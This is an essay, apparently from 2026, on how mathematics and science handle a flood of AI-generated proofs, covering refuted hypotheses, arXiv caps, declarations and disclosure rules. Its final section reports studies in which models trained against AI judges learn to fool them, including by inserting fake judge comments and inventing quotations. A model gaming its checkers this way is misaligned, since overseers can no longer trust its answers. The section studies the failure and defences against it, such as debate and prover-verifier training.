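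Other hardness assumptions were refuted at about the same time. William Gasarch listed two on Computational Complexity on 1 November. One was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps, but Anthropic had found an algorithm that takes n^1.9992. The other was that finding shortest paths takes about n³ steps, but an algorithm now does it in n^2.9995. Gasarch suggested assuming exponents of 1.5 and 2.5 next, at least until AI improves on those too. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another assumption in November.

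The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, if P and NP differ, even approximate answers to many problems are hard to find. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) announced on 30 October a talk by Dana Moshkovitz on the conjecture's proof. Results that had assumed both the conjecture and that P and NP differ now need only the second assumption.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that theorists should prove more limits without relying on any hypothesis. Only such proofs fully protect against a hypothesis turning out to be false, but present methods work mainly for restricted kinds of computation. Brunner and colleagues instead list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH fails as well.

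### Results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis

After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, authors could delete the assumption from their papers. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among the remainders left after division by a fixed number. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for primes that relied on this wider hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed, under the same hypothesis, that the test only needs to repeat a quick check with every whole number up to 2(ln n)². For a number with 1,024 binary digits, that is about a million checks. A number that passes them all is now proven prime without any assumption.

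The proof settled some questions unexpectedly. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev claimed that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 outweigh those leaving remainder 1. He gave each prime p the weight e^(−xp) and let x shrink towards zero, which brings in larger and larger primes. G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and Edmund Landau showed that this claim is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one Dirichlet L-function, so it is now a theorem. In 1988 Akio Fujii conjectured that the same primes outweigh the others with the weight e^(−(xp)^α) for every positive α. *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026) uses the new theorem to show that they do so only up to a critical α of about 20.4. Above that value, each group outweighs the other by arbitrarily large amounts infinitely often. Neroli also proved another of Fujii's conjectures, about a different family of weights.

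One proof can remove the need for several layers of assumptions. The Riemann hypothesis implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, which limits how fast the zeta function grows. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (Pintz, 2026) assumes only the Lindelöf hypothesis and derives a limit on how many zeros a large class of related functions can have in a certain region. That limit now holds unconditionally.

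For other results, only some of the assumptions have been proved. In *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026), each theorem about primes over the whole numbers assumes a Riemann hypothesis and a separate conjecture about averages of ratios of L-functions. The theorem on Goldbach's problem, which concerns sums of two primes, needs the Riemann hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions. That case is now proved, but the theorem still depends on the ratios conjecture.

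### When numerical evidence misleads

People believe the exponential time hypothesis partly because many good researchers have failed to refute it, and they believe the Riemann hypothesis partly because computers have checked trillions of zeros. Numerical evidence of this kind has supported false conjectures before.

The logarithmic integral li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x, is a good estimate of the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and li(x) is about 130 too high there. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, which cites papers by Jan Büthe and by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen, li(x) is never too low for x up to 10¹⁹, but it must be too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

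Littlewood had already proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often. He didn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, so he gave a separate argument for each case. Covering both cases is another way to handle an unsettled claim, because the conclusion then doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

π(x) first overtakes li(x) at such a large x because of the form of their difference. Measured in units of √x/ln x, li(x) − π(x) is roughly 1 plus a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros of the zeta function. The 1 comes from the squares of primes. A pair of zeros at heights γ and −γ gives a wave of size 2/γ. The largest wave has size 0.14, and the 20 largest add up to only 0.98, so they couldn't cancel the 1 even if they all reached their lowest points together. Many more waves have to line up closely, and because they repeat in ln x rather than x, this first happens at an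 enormous x.

The numerical evidence for the Mertens conjecture, which is false, was misleading in the same way. Among the whole numbers from 1 to x that aren't divisible by any square above 1, let M(x) be the count of those with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number. For x = 10, the first group is 1, 6 and 10 and the second is 2, 3, 5 and 7, so M(10) = −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens checked a table up to 10,000 and conjectured that M(x) always lies between −√x and √x for x above 1. Computers have since confirmed this up to 10¹⁶, and in that range the absolute value of M(x) stays below 0.6√x once x exceeds 200.

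Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele nevertheless disproved the conjecture in 1985. They calculated 2,000 zeros of the zeta function to high precision and showed that the corresponding waves line up well enough somewhere to push M(x) past √x, but their proof doesn't give a particular x at which this happens.

Checking larger values of x added little evidence because M(x)/√x is expected to grow very slowly. One conjecture has its largest values following a power of ln ln ln x, and ln ln ln x rises only from about 0.8 at x = 10⁴ to 1.3 at x = 10¹⁶. Theory was a better guide than the computations. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that the Mertens conjecture would imply whole-number relations among the heights of the zeros that number theorists had no reason to expect.

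The Mertens conjecture also implies the Riemann hypothesis, so the conclusion turned out true 41 years after its premise failed.

Numerical evidence can still be useful, but how much it supports a conjecture depends on whether a false one would probably have failed the tests already run. The same is true of failed searches for a fast algorithm. Decades of failure by human researchers were evidence for the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but they showed only what people could find, and by 2026 much stronger AI systems were also searching.

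### The abc conjecture

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a proof is correct, as they did over a proposed proof of the abc conjecture that one person wrote without AI.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers a + b = c with no common factor. The radical, r, is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r = 30, and c is about r^1.43. The conjecture is that for any power above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many triples have c greater than r to that power.

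A stronger form of the conjecture, that c is always less than r², shows why mathematicians want to use it, since it would prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z are positive integers with no common factor. The radical r is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Here c is zⁿ, so zⁿ would be less than z⁶ and n would be at most 5. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem for n = 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s, so no cases would remain. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem by another route in the 1990s.

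Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted his claimed proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012, in four papers that total more than 500 pages and rest on extensive new theory. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that the step called Corollary 3.12 had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory by oversimplifying it. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but had stepped aside from the decision, and few experts outside his circle changed their minds after publication.

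The full usual process of expert reading, a face-to-face meeting and peer review had therefore not produced agreement. In 2025 Mochizuki himself argued for translating the theory into Lean, but no complete formal proof had appeared by the end of that year.

A successful translation would show that the abc conjecture is true, because the conjecture takes only a few lines to state and anyone could check those lines without learning Mochizuki's theory. A failed attempt might settle much less, because Mochizuki could answer that the translators had misread his definitions, as he said of Scholze and Stix.

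The dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has done little damage to other work, because most number theorists still write "assuming the abc conjecture" in theorems that depend on it. Mathematicians who disagree about the proof can therefore agree on all of these theorems and differ only about whether the assumption is still needed.

### Tracing a failed assumption

This kind of reliance is tolerable because the theorem states the assumption. That allowed researchers to identify, within weeks of the ETH refutation, which old results were false, which survived in weaker form and which needed a new basis.

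This works only if the assumption is stated exactly. Brunner and colleagues found that authors had used the name "Weak ETH" for at least three different hypotheses. Molter distinguishes three versions of ETH itself, which differ in whether one algorithm must work for every c and whether someone can calculate how large n must be.

Experimental papers list their sources, but a citation doesn't show whether a paper's conclusion depends on the cited finding. This matters when the finding turns out to be wrong, as happened with crystal structures from Geoffrey Chang's laboratory in California. In 2001 the laboratory published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein that moves fatty molecules across a cell membrane. In 2006 a Swiss group published the structure of a related protein, which had a very different shape. Chang then discovered that a computer program had swapped two columns of data,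 turning the MsbA structure inside out, and his group retracted five papers.

Some of the work built on the MsbA structure was easy to trace. Other researchers had used it as a template for models of a human protein that pumps drugs out of cancer cells. They named the template in their papers, so readers knew which models were no longer supported.

The structure had also influenced decisions that a list of citations would not show, such as referees turning down papers and researchers not trying experiments because it made them look pointless. The journal Science reported that biochemists whose experiments contradicted the structure had struggled to publish their results.

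Better records would help with the first kind of damage. Researchers could list the few findings their conclusion depends on, and a database could alert them if one of those findings failed. But conclusions rarely follow from experimental evidence by strict logic. If a repeat finds an effect 85% smaller than the original, as was typical in the cancer replication project, researchers who relied on the original still have to work out how much of their own conclusion holds.

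## Rules for sorting incoming claims

Stating a theorem's assumptions limits what is lost if one of them fails, but someone still has to decide which new claims to check. Preprint servers, funders and groups of mathematicians have written rules for this, most of them since the summer of 2025. A rule helps experts only if it reduces the number of claims that reach them or the hours they spend on each one, but several of the new rules mainly move the work to other people.

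### Limits on quantity

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that before AI, practical limits kept most people from writing papers very fast, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded those limits. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as in September 2024, and these produced almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures.

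Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. He says this can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026, 404 Media).

In the cap's first month, submissions rose again, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. We can't tell from one month how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

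A monthly limit on papers per person might not reduce submissions much. If 1,000 people submit one paper each in a month and 20 people submit ten each, a limit of two per person removes 160 of the 1,200 papers, or 13%. It removes none if each of the 20 shares the submitting with four co-authors, and it does not prevent growth that comes from many people each writing one more paper. In mathematics, Nee and colleagues found that 0.49% of authors had at least ten papers in the first eight months of 2026. The limit would have allowed each of them 16 in that time, so it would not have affected someone who posted ten at an even pace.

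Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints, objects that arXiv limits every author because of a problem it blames on a small share of them. A paper mill can rotate its submitters, while a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to wait. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so one moderator's judgement can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. The blogger telescoper (2026) likewise expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

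Avasthi would sort papers by their evidence instead. Submissions with raw data, code and a record of what the AI tools did would move quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This suits experimental work better than pure mathematics, where a proof has no raw data behind it. A Lean file could serve as the evidence there, though. The approach also depends on such records staying hard to fake.

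arXiv could stop people taking turns by counting every author instead of only the submitter. But then a student might be unable to post a first paper because a supervisor had already used both places on other projects.

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted at most six grant applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. An application with several leaders counts toward each leader's limit. NIH announced the limit after one investigator sent more than 40 applications in a single round, and it suspected that AI had written some of the bulk applications it was receiving. NIH said few investigators had been sending more than six a year, so the limit stops extreme cases but can do little about a general rise in applications. It also makes scientists more reluctant to co-lead a colleague's project.

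Submission limits may also improve the quality of submissions, because people who can send only a few papers have a reason to pick their best. This works only if they can tell which ones are best.

### Making someone answer for the work

Another rule requires a person to vouch for each claim. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing arXiv author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. The change takes almost none of the moderators' time, but it is hardest on people who know nobody in the field.

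In May arXiv added a possible one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples include citations to nonexistent papers and notes left in by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. An author who overlooks these has probably not read the paper carefully, so a moderator can reject it without judging the science.

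Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). An author can also evade it easily by asking a second model to remove the stray notes and invented references, and still not understand the argument. A program that only looked for non-existent papers would miss an invented theorem attributed to a real paper, as happened in First Proof.

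Tao's proposal, that people should publish only results on which they could give an expert-level talk, is much harder to evade. Someone who has to understand a proof well enough to answer questions can't vouch for many in a month, so the rule would restore some of the limit that the labour of writing used to impose. But testing an author with a one-hour talk to 30 specialists would take 30 hours of their combined time, not much less than the 40 hours assumed earlier for a full check of one proof. A community could therefore test only a sample of authors this way.

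A strict version could also exclude a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The talk tests understanding, so it works best for claims that experts would otherwise have to check by following the argument.

### Two declarations

A central idea of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is that a person must answer for a result. A working group convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology published it on 2 June, after a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and by 19 June it had 2,616 signatories.

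The working group asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible. It says human authors alone are responsible for errors and missing citations, whatever tools they used. It asks mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to support public laboratories independent of industry. For results from automated methods, it suggests requiring a human description of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or a review before submission. It also urges governments to regulate the AI industry and to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

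On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a shorter statement in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that companies harm mathematics by using open problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a means to understanding. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or credit earlier work. They call on mathematicians, AI companies and society to respond urgently, but propose no rule that an editor or a company could apply.

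Critics have answered in several ways. The commentator profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, says the declaration essentially affirms established norms and calls on people not to let AI disrupt them. András Juhász argues that public knowledge should grow no matter who makes the discoveries, which applies to the medallists' complaint about companies solving famous problems. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, warn that blanket bans would push people to use AI where nobody can see it. That is a good argument against Max Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, but neither declaration asks for a general ban.

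Insisting on peer review sends more papers to the same referees, whose time is already short, and the Leiden group does not address this problem. The group's request for precise references and formal proofs is more useful to referees, because authors would do work that would otherwise fall to them.

### Disclosure and the October release

The medallists' statement led to more specific rules. OpenAI responded by approaching some mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer.

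Some mathematicians doubted that the group was independent. Hairer (2026) replied in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid, hold their discussions among themselves and have accepted no limits on what they say publicly, apart from ordinary confidentiality. This answers the worry about money, but the group still had to respond to a release that OpenAI had already decided to make.

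AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on private models, then gives practical advice for those that do so anyway. More than 600 people replied to the group's survey, and a "clear plurality", possibly less than a majority, supported the recommendations.

AGMAI divides results by whether anyone understands them. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody fully understands it, the laboratory should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, have a model rewrite the proof as a readable paper, and formalize the proof as far as possible. It should also supply a file containing only the formal statement, so that a program can check that the Lean proof proves exactly that statement.

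OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says it drew on AGMAI's recommendations. It followed some of them:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Used a private model and said it would continue |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
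| Time and estimated cost for every result | Gave computing estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of results and promised more |
| A repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository, kept old versions public and said it was looking at other hosts |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems in all |
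| Support for human understanding, with outside institutions distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

Apart from the private testing, the clearest shortfall is in the record of how the results came about, which covers only ten of the 372, or less than 3%. A week was too short to formalize everything or to arrange a new repository, but OpenAI presumably already had the other prompts. It also promised better citations and exposition only for future releases, although AGMAI had asked laboratories to do the best they could with their models before releasing anything.

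The guidelines still seem to have had some effect. Unlike OpenAI's August announcement, the October release included the number of problems tried, which gives readers the model's success rate but not its base rate.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) thinks OpenAI used the advisers for legitimacy while ignoring their first request. In its statement on the release, AHM (2026) urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. Constantin reports that AGMAI itself warned of a "two-tier system", in which laboratories get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI answers that it needs to test its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists, and that it is working to release this one.

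Ending private testing would have kept all 722 manuscripts out of the October queue, but perhaps not for long. Goldberg (2026) writes in *Mathematics and AI* that since the summer a single prompt has been enough to solve some difficult problems, including some that Goldberg had tried and failed to solve. Once a stronger model is public, many people can give it the same problems, and their papers would arrive without a common format or a count of failures.

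Rules that require individual authors to disclose AI use can also put honest people at a disadvantage. Authors may fear that readers will take their work less seriously if they admit to using AI, and a moderator usually can't prove that an author hid it. Editors can reduce the problem by using disclosure to decide how to check a paper rather than whether to consider it.

### Labels for what has been checked

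A label can save readers from repeating a check that someone has already made. On Bloom's Erdős problems site, each problem's status shows whether it is open or solved and, for some solutions, that Lean has verified the proof. A companion list that Tao set up separates new AI solutions from ones that a model found in print and from formal versions of known proofs. This makes it harder to mistake a published solution for a new one, as happened with GPT-5's ten Erdős problems.

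The main difficulty is that a claim can be well checked in one respect and not in another, so a single ladder from "unverified" to "verified" can mislead. These examples come from the cases described earlier:

| Result | Steps checked | Statement checked | Explained by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, late November 2026 | Yes, by several kernels | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's October results with complete Lean proofs, as of 10 October | Yes, by Lean | Not confirmed | Mostly not |
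| The unit-distance counterexample, May 2026 | Yes, by mathematicians | Yes, by the same readers | Yes |

A single ranking with formal proofs at the top would place the October results above the unit-distance counterexample, even though nobody had confirmed what the October results' formal statements meant. Labeling each check separately avoids this. Each label should also name the checker, because readers learn much less from OpenAI's August label "agent-reviewed" than from the signatures of nine mathematicians.

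Labels can be wrong or out of date, and keeping them accurate takes work. Bloom can do it for one list of problems that he knows well, but a general registry needs specialists from every field or has to limit itself to what a computer can confirm. Palomar accepts only Lean-verified mathematics, so it can't include a correct proof that nobody has formalized. Even a careful label affects what people read. If most readers skip anything marked "unchecked", a good proof from an unknown author may keep that label for years.

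### A separate place for AI-written proofs

In *ProofForum*, Marco Trombetti (2026), a professor in Naples, proposes giving AI-written mathematics its own venue. He built the site so that mathematicians could openly examine such proofs, find and repair gaps, point out earlier work and eventually certify a result. He compares it to GitHub, where programmers share and correct code.

Trombetti gives two reasons for the site. First, the usual idea of authorship doesn't fit a proof that one person prompted, a model wrote and another person spent days repairing, so the site would record each contribution. Second, a public record could prevent waste, because several groups may now be paying to generate the same argument without knowing about one another. Records of failed attempts, which few journals would publish, would be useful too.

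Trombetti has posted AI-written papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He has not checked every detail himself, and he says this is partly the point of the experiment. It is also the weakness of the plan, because only a small share of the proofs on a site that accepts them unchecked will be correct unless something filters them. He does not report how many proofs readers have checked, and in September 2026 the site was too new for such a count to be informative.

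The venue keeps unread proofs away from journal referees, who see only those that someone has found worth repairing. But the repairs still take expert hours. Experts are more likely to give those hours if they get credit, so the plan for recording contributions matters more than having a separate venue.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, recommends curated repositories, new formats for publishing databases and exposition, and changes to academic incentives so that departments recognise more kinds of work. It also acknowledges that many of these changes may temporarily add to faculty workloads.

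Changing the incentives could help young mathematicians, whom the flood of proofs harms most. Goldberg argues that departments judge them by the open problems they solve, while a new model may soon solve in minutes a problem that would take a doctoral student four years. A student who turns a long AI-written proof into a short, clear one may learn a great deal, but currently gets little credit for it.

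### Removing the reward

Software developers have already tried the opposite, giving less credit for claims. Curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws, and by January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

AI makes it easy to write vulnerability reports, but curl's small security team has to spend time investigating each one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports used to identify real vulnerabilities, but that the rate fell below 5% in 2025. The project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send badly researched ones.

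Ending the payments also penalised careful researchers, including those who used AI well. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers had sent the project a long list of suspected bugs found with AI tools, and dozens were real.

By April 2026 Stenberg was seeing far fewer worthless reports, but so many good ones that they took up hours of his day. Ending the bounty may have reduced the worthless reports, but AI tools had also improved, and one project's experience isn't enough to separate the two effects. A rule that discourages careless claims could not have prevented the new workload, because the good reports were worth reading.

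Mathematicians rarely pay for proofs, but they reward people who announce solutions to famous problems. The nearest equivalent to ending the bounty would be to give no credit for a solution until its author supplies a formal proof or finds someone to check it. This would also discourage careless claims, but neither measure would help experts read the good ones.

### Who does the work and who is left out

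The rules differ most in what happens to the work they take away from experts:

| Rule | Effect on experts' work | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on papers or applications | Small reduction, if people don't take turns submitting | Productive groups, and scientists who co-lead many projects |
| Endorsement | Moves the first judgement from moderators to existing authors | People without contacts |
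| Expert-level talk | Moves the work of understanding to the author | Authors of correct results that nobody can explain yet |
| Prompts, costs and failures | Little direct reduction, but helps experts choose what to check | Honest authors, if readers hold AI use against them |
| Formal proof with a clear statement | Large reduction for the steps | Fields that lack library definitions, and people without strong models or large computers |
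| Labels | Avoids repeated checks, but someone has to maintain the labels | Work that nobody has volunteered to check |
| Separate venue | Moves the work from referees to volunteers | AI-written proofs that attract no readers |
| No reward for unchecked claims | Fewer careless claims, but no fewer good ones | Careful people who need the reward |

Formal proofs reduce the work of verification the most, especially if their statements use library definitions. But a rule that required both a formal proof and library definitions would exclude whole subjects, such as the part of geometry that includes the Hodge conjecture. A fairer rule would put claims that have both in a faster queue and keep a slower one for the rest.

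Caps and endorsements are easier to introduce, which explains why arXiv started with them. They are reasonable emergency measures for moderators, who judge each paper quickly and don't check whether its theorems are true. They help a referee much less when each proof takes a day and a half to check. They also select papers by how much people have submitted or whom they know, which are poor guides to whether a particular paper is right.

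A preprint server or journal can't tell from these rules alone how many good claims it is turning away. It could estimate the number by asking experts to read a small random sample of the work it would otherwise exclude. Good work may be rare enough for a small sample to miss, so the server or journal should also test its rules on papers already known to be right, including some by people outside universities.

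## What this shows about overseeing AI

AI companies also get more work from AI than they can check. They use their own models to write code, run experiments and study the safety of later models, and they have to decide how much of that work to rely on. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of using limited human judgement to supervise AI work that is too large or too hard to check directly.

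### The argument

The experience of mathematicians and scientists suggests a general argument about relying on AI:

1. AI answers cost far less to produce than to check.
2. The amount of checking that people can trust grows slowly.
3. Nobody should rely on an unchecked answer where an error would be costly.
4. Therefore, where errors are costly, the limit on safe reliance is how much people can check, and generating more answers does not raise it.

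Suppose a company gets 1,000 answers a month from an AI system and can check 50 of them. It can safely use at most 50, even if the system writes 2,000.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a qualification. With 50 checks, the company can get at most 50 usable answers, but it can use only the ones that turn out to be right, so the number also depends on the quality of the generator. If a better generator raises the share of right answers from 10% to 50%, the same 50 checks produce 25 usable answers instead of five.

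### Claims that come with a certificate

A good certificate can make an answer much easier to check than to produce. Lean's kernels checked the steps of the Riemann proof in minutes, though people would have needed years to read them. The premise that answers are harder to check than to produce is false for claims like this.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that having a kernel check a proof saves less work than it seems to. A mathematician who reads a proof line by line also notices whether the statement makes sense, because following the argument requires understanding the objects in it. When a kernel checks the steps, someone has to examine the statement separately.

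The same is true of software. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything the owner cares about. For example, a proof that a login program accepts only the correct password doesn't rule out a leak through timing unless the specification also covers how long the program takes to respond. If the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letters are right, an attacker can work out the password letter by letter.

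Claims without a certificate are therefore harder to verify than to generate. The same can be true of a formal statement that uses many new definitions or describes something outside mathematics.

### Training against an AI judge

The premise that trusted checking grows slowly assumes that people do most of it. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI checker, so checking could grow as fast as the number of answers. Evidence that the checker is reliable grows more slowly, because people have to compare its verdicts with answers they already know. That evidence can go out of date if the company trains an answer-generating model to satisfy the checker.

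Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly this can happen. Wang trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them for answers that a fixed AI judge believed. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps, on problems it had not trained on:

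| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The largest judge in the table, with about 15 times as many parameters as the generator, was the hardest to fool. The share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 16% to 47% during training. It also accepted a slightly larger generator's clear, well-written solution, which ended with the incorrect sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

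Rewarding correct answers directly left the small generator's accuracy roughly where it started, so the judges explain the falls in the table but not the lack of a gain. All these models are tiny by current standards, which makes the percentages weak evidence about the leading ones. It is also possible to exploit a judge without training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern in code and competition mathematics by generating many answers and keeping the ones the judge scored highest.

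### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping the judge by having two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer. The judge, a person or a weaker model, then decides which system is right. A judge who can't solve the problem may still be able to settle a narrow dispute about one step. If false claims are easier to attack than true ones, each system's best strategy is to tell the truth.

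In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training one Gemini model in two roles. The generator solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which stays fixed, reads the solution and the critique and gives eight verdicts. If six favour the generator, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

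Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The gain of two percentage points matters less than the fact that accuracy didn't collapse. On a task with no known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

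Critics can exploit judges too. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited its objections to between 50 and 150 words. This kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge.

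A critic can also help without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer unopposed. Under the paper's main instructions, a critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two.

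In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked fewer claims itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. These two conditions plausibly explain the failures, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A developer can test for both before relying on a critic. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

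People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for a true statement and one for a false one. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, their accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

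After the debate, people were still wrong about two times in five. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance.

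Most people who use AI today have no critic to help them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge in a consultancy to someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Earlier experiments found that judges do worse in consultancy than in debate, but many of those experiments made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer by letting the model defend its own answer, and judges still did better with debate in three pairings.

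These studies weaken the premise that trusted checking must grow slowly, but they don't refute it. Researchers knew the right answers in every test, and a debate about an open question might go differently.

### Training a prover to convince a weaker verifier

A developer can also train the generator to write answers that are easier to check. In prover-verifier training, a prover writes solutions and a weaker verifier learns to judge them. The verifier should accept the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every solution with a wrong answer, however persuasive (soundness). Lean's kernel is designed to achieve soundness by applying fixed rules, while a trained verifier has to learn it from examples.

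In 2024, researchers at OpenAI found that this kind of training made the prover less accurate. It solved about 60% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called the difference a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. They first train the solver to get the right answer, then leave it unchanged. The translator rewrites the solver's solution to be easier to check, while keeping the same answer. It also practises a "sneaky" role, writing convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, including sneaky ones from earlier rounds.

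The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. A single prover trained to do both jobs was correct on 22.3%. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

Kim and Lee prove that if every part of the system reaches its ideal end state, the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is both complete and sound. But they assume that training can produce a perfect verifier, which is doubtful when the verifier is much weaker than the prover. The training also needs problems with known answers, and the experiment used old, small models. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

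### Audits and learning from use

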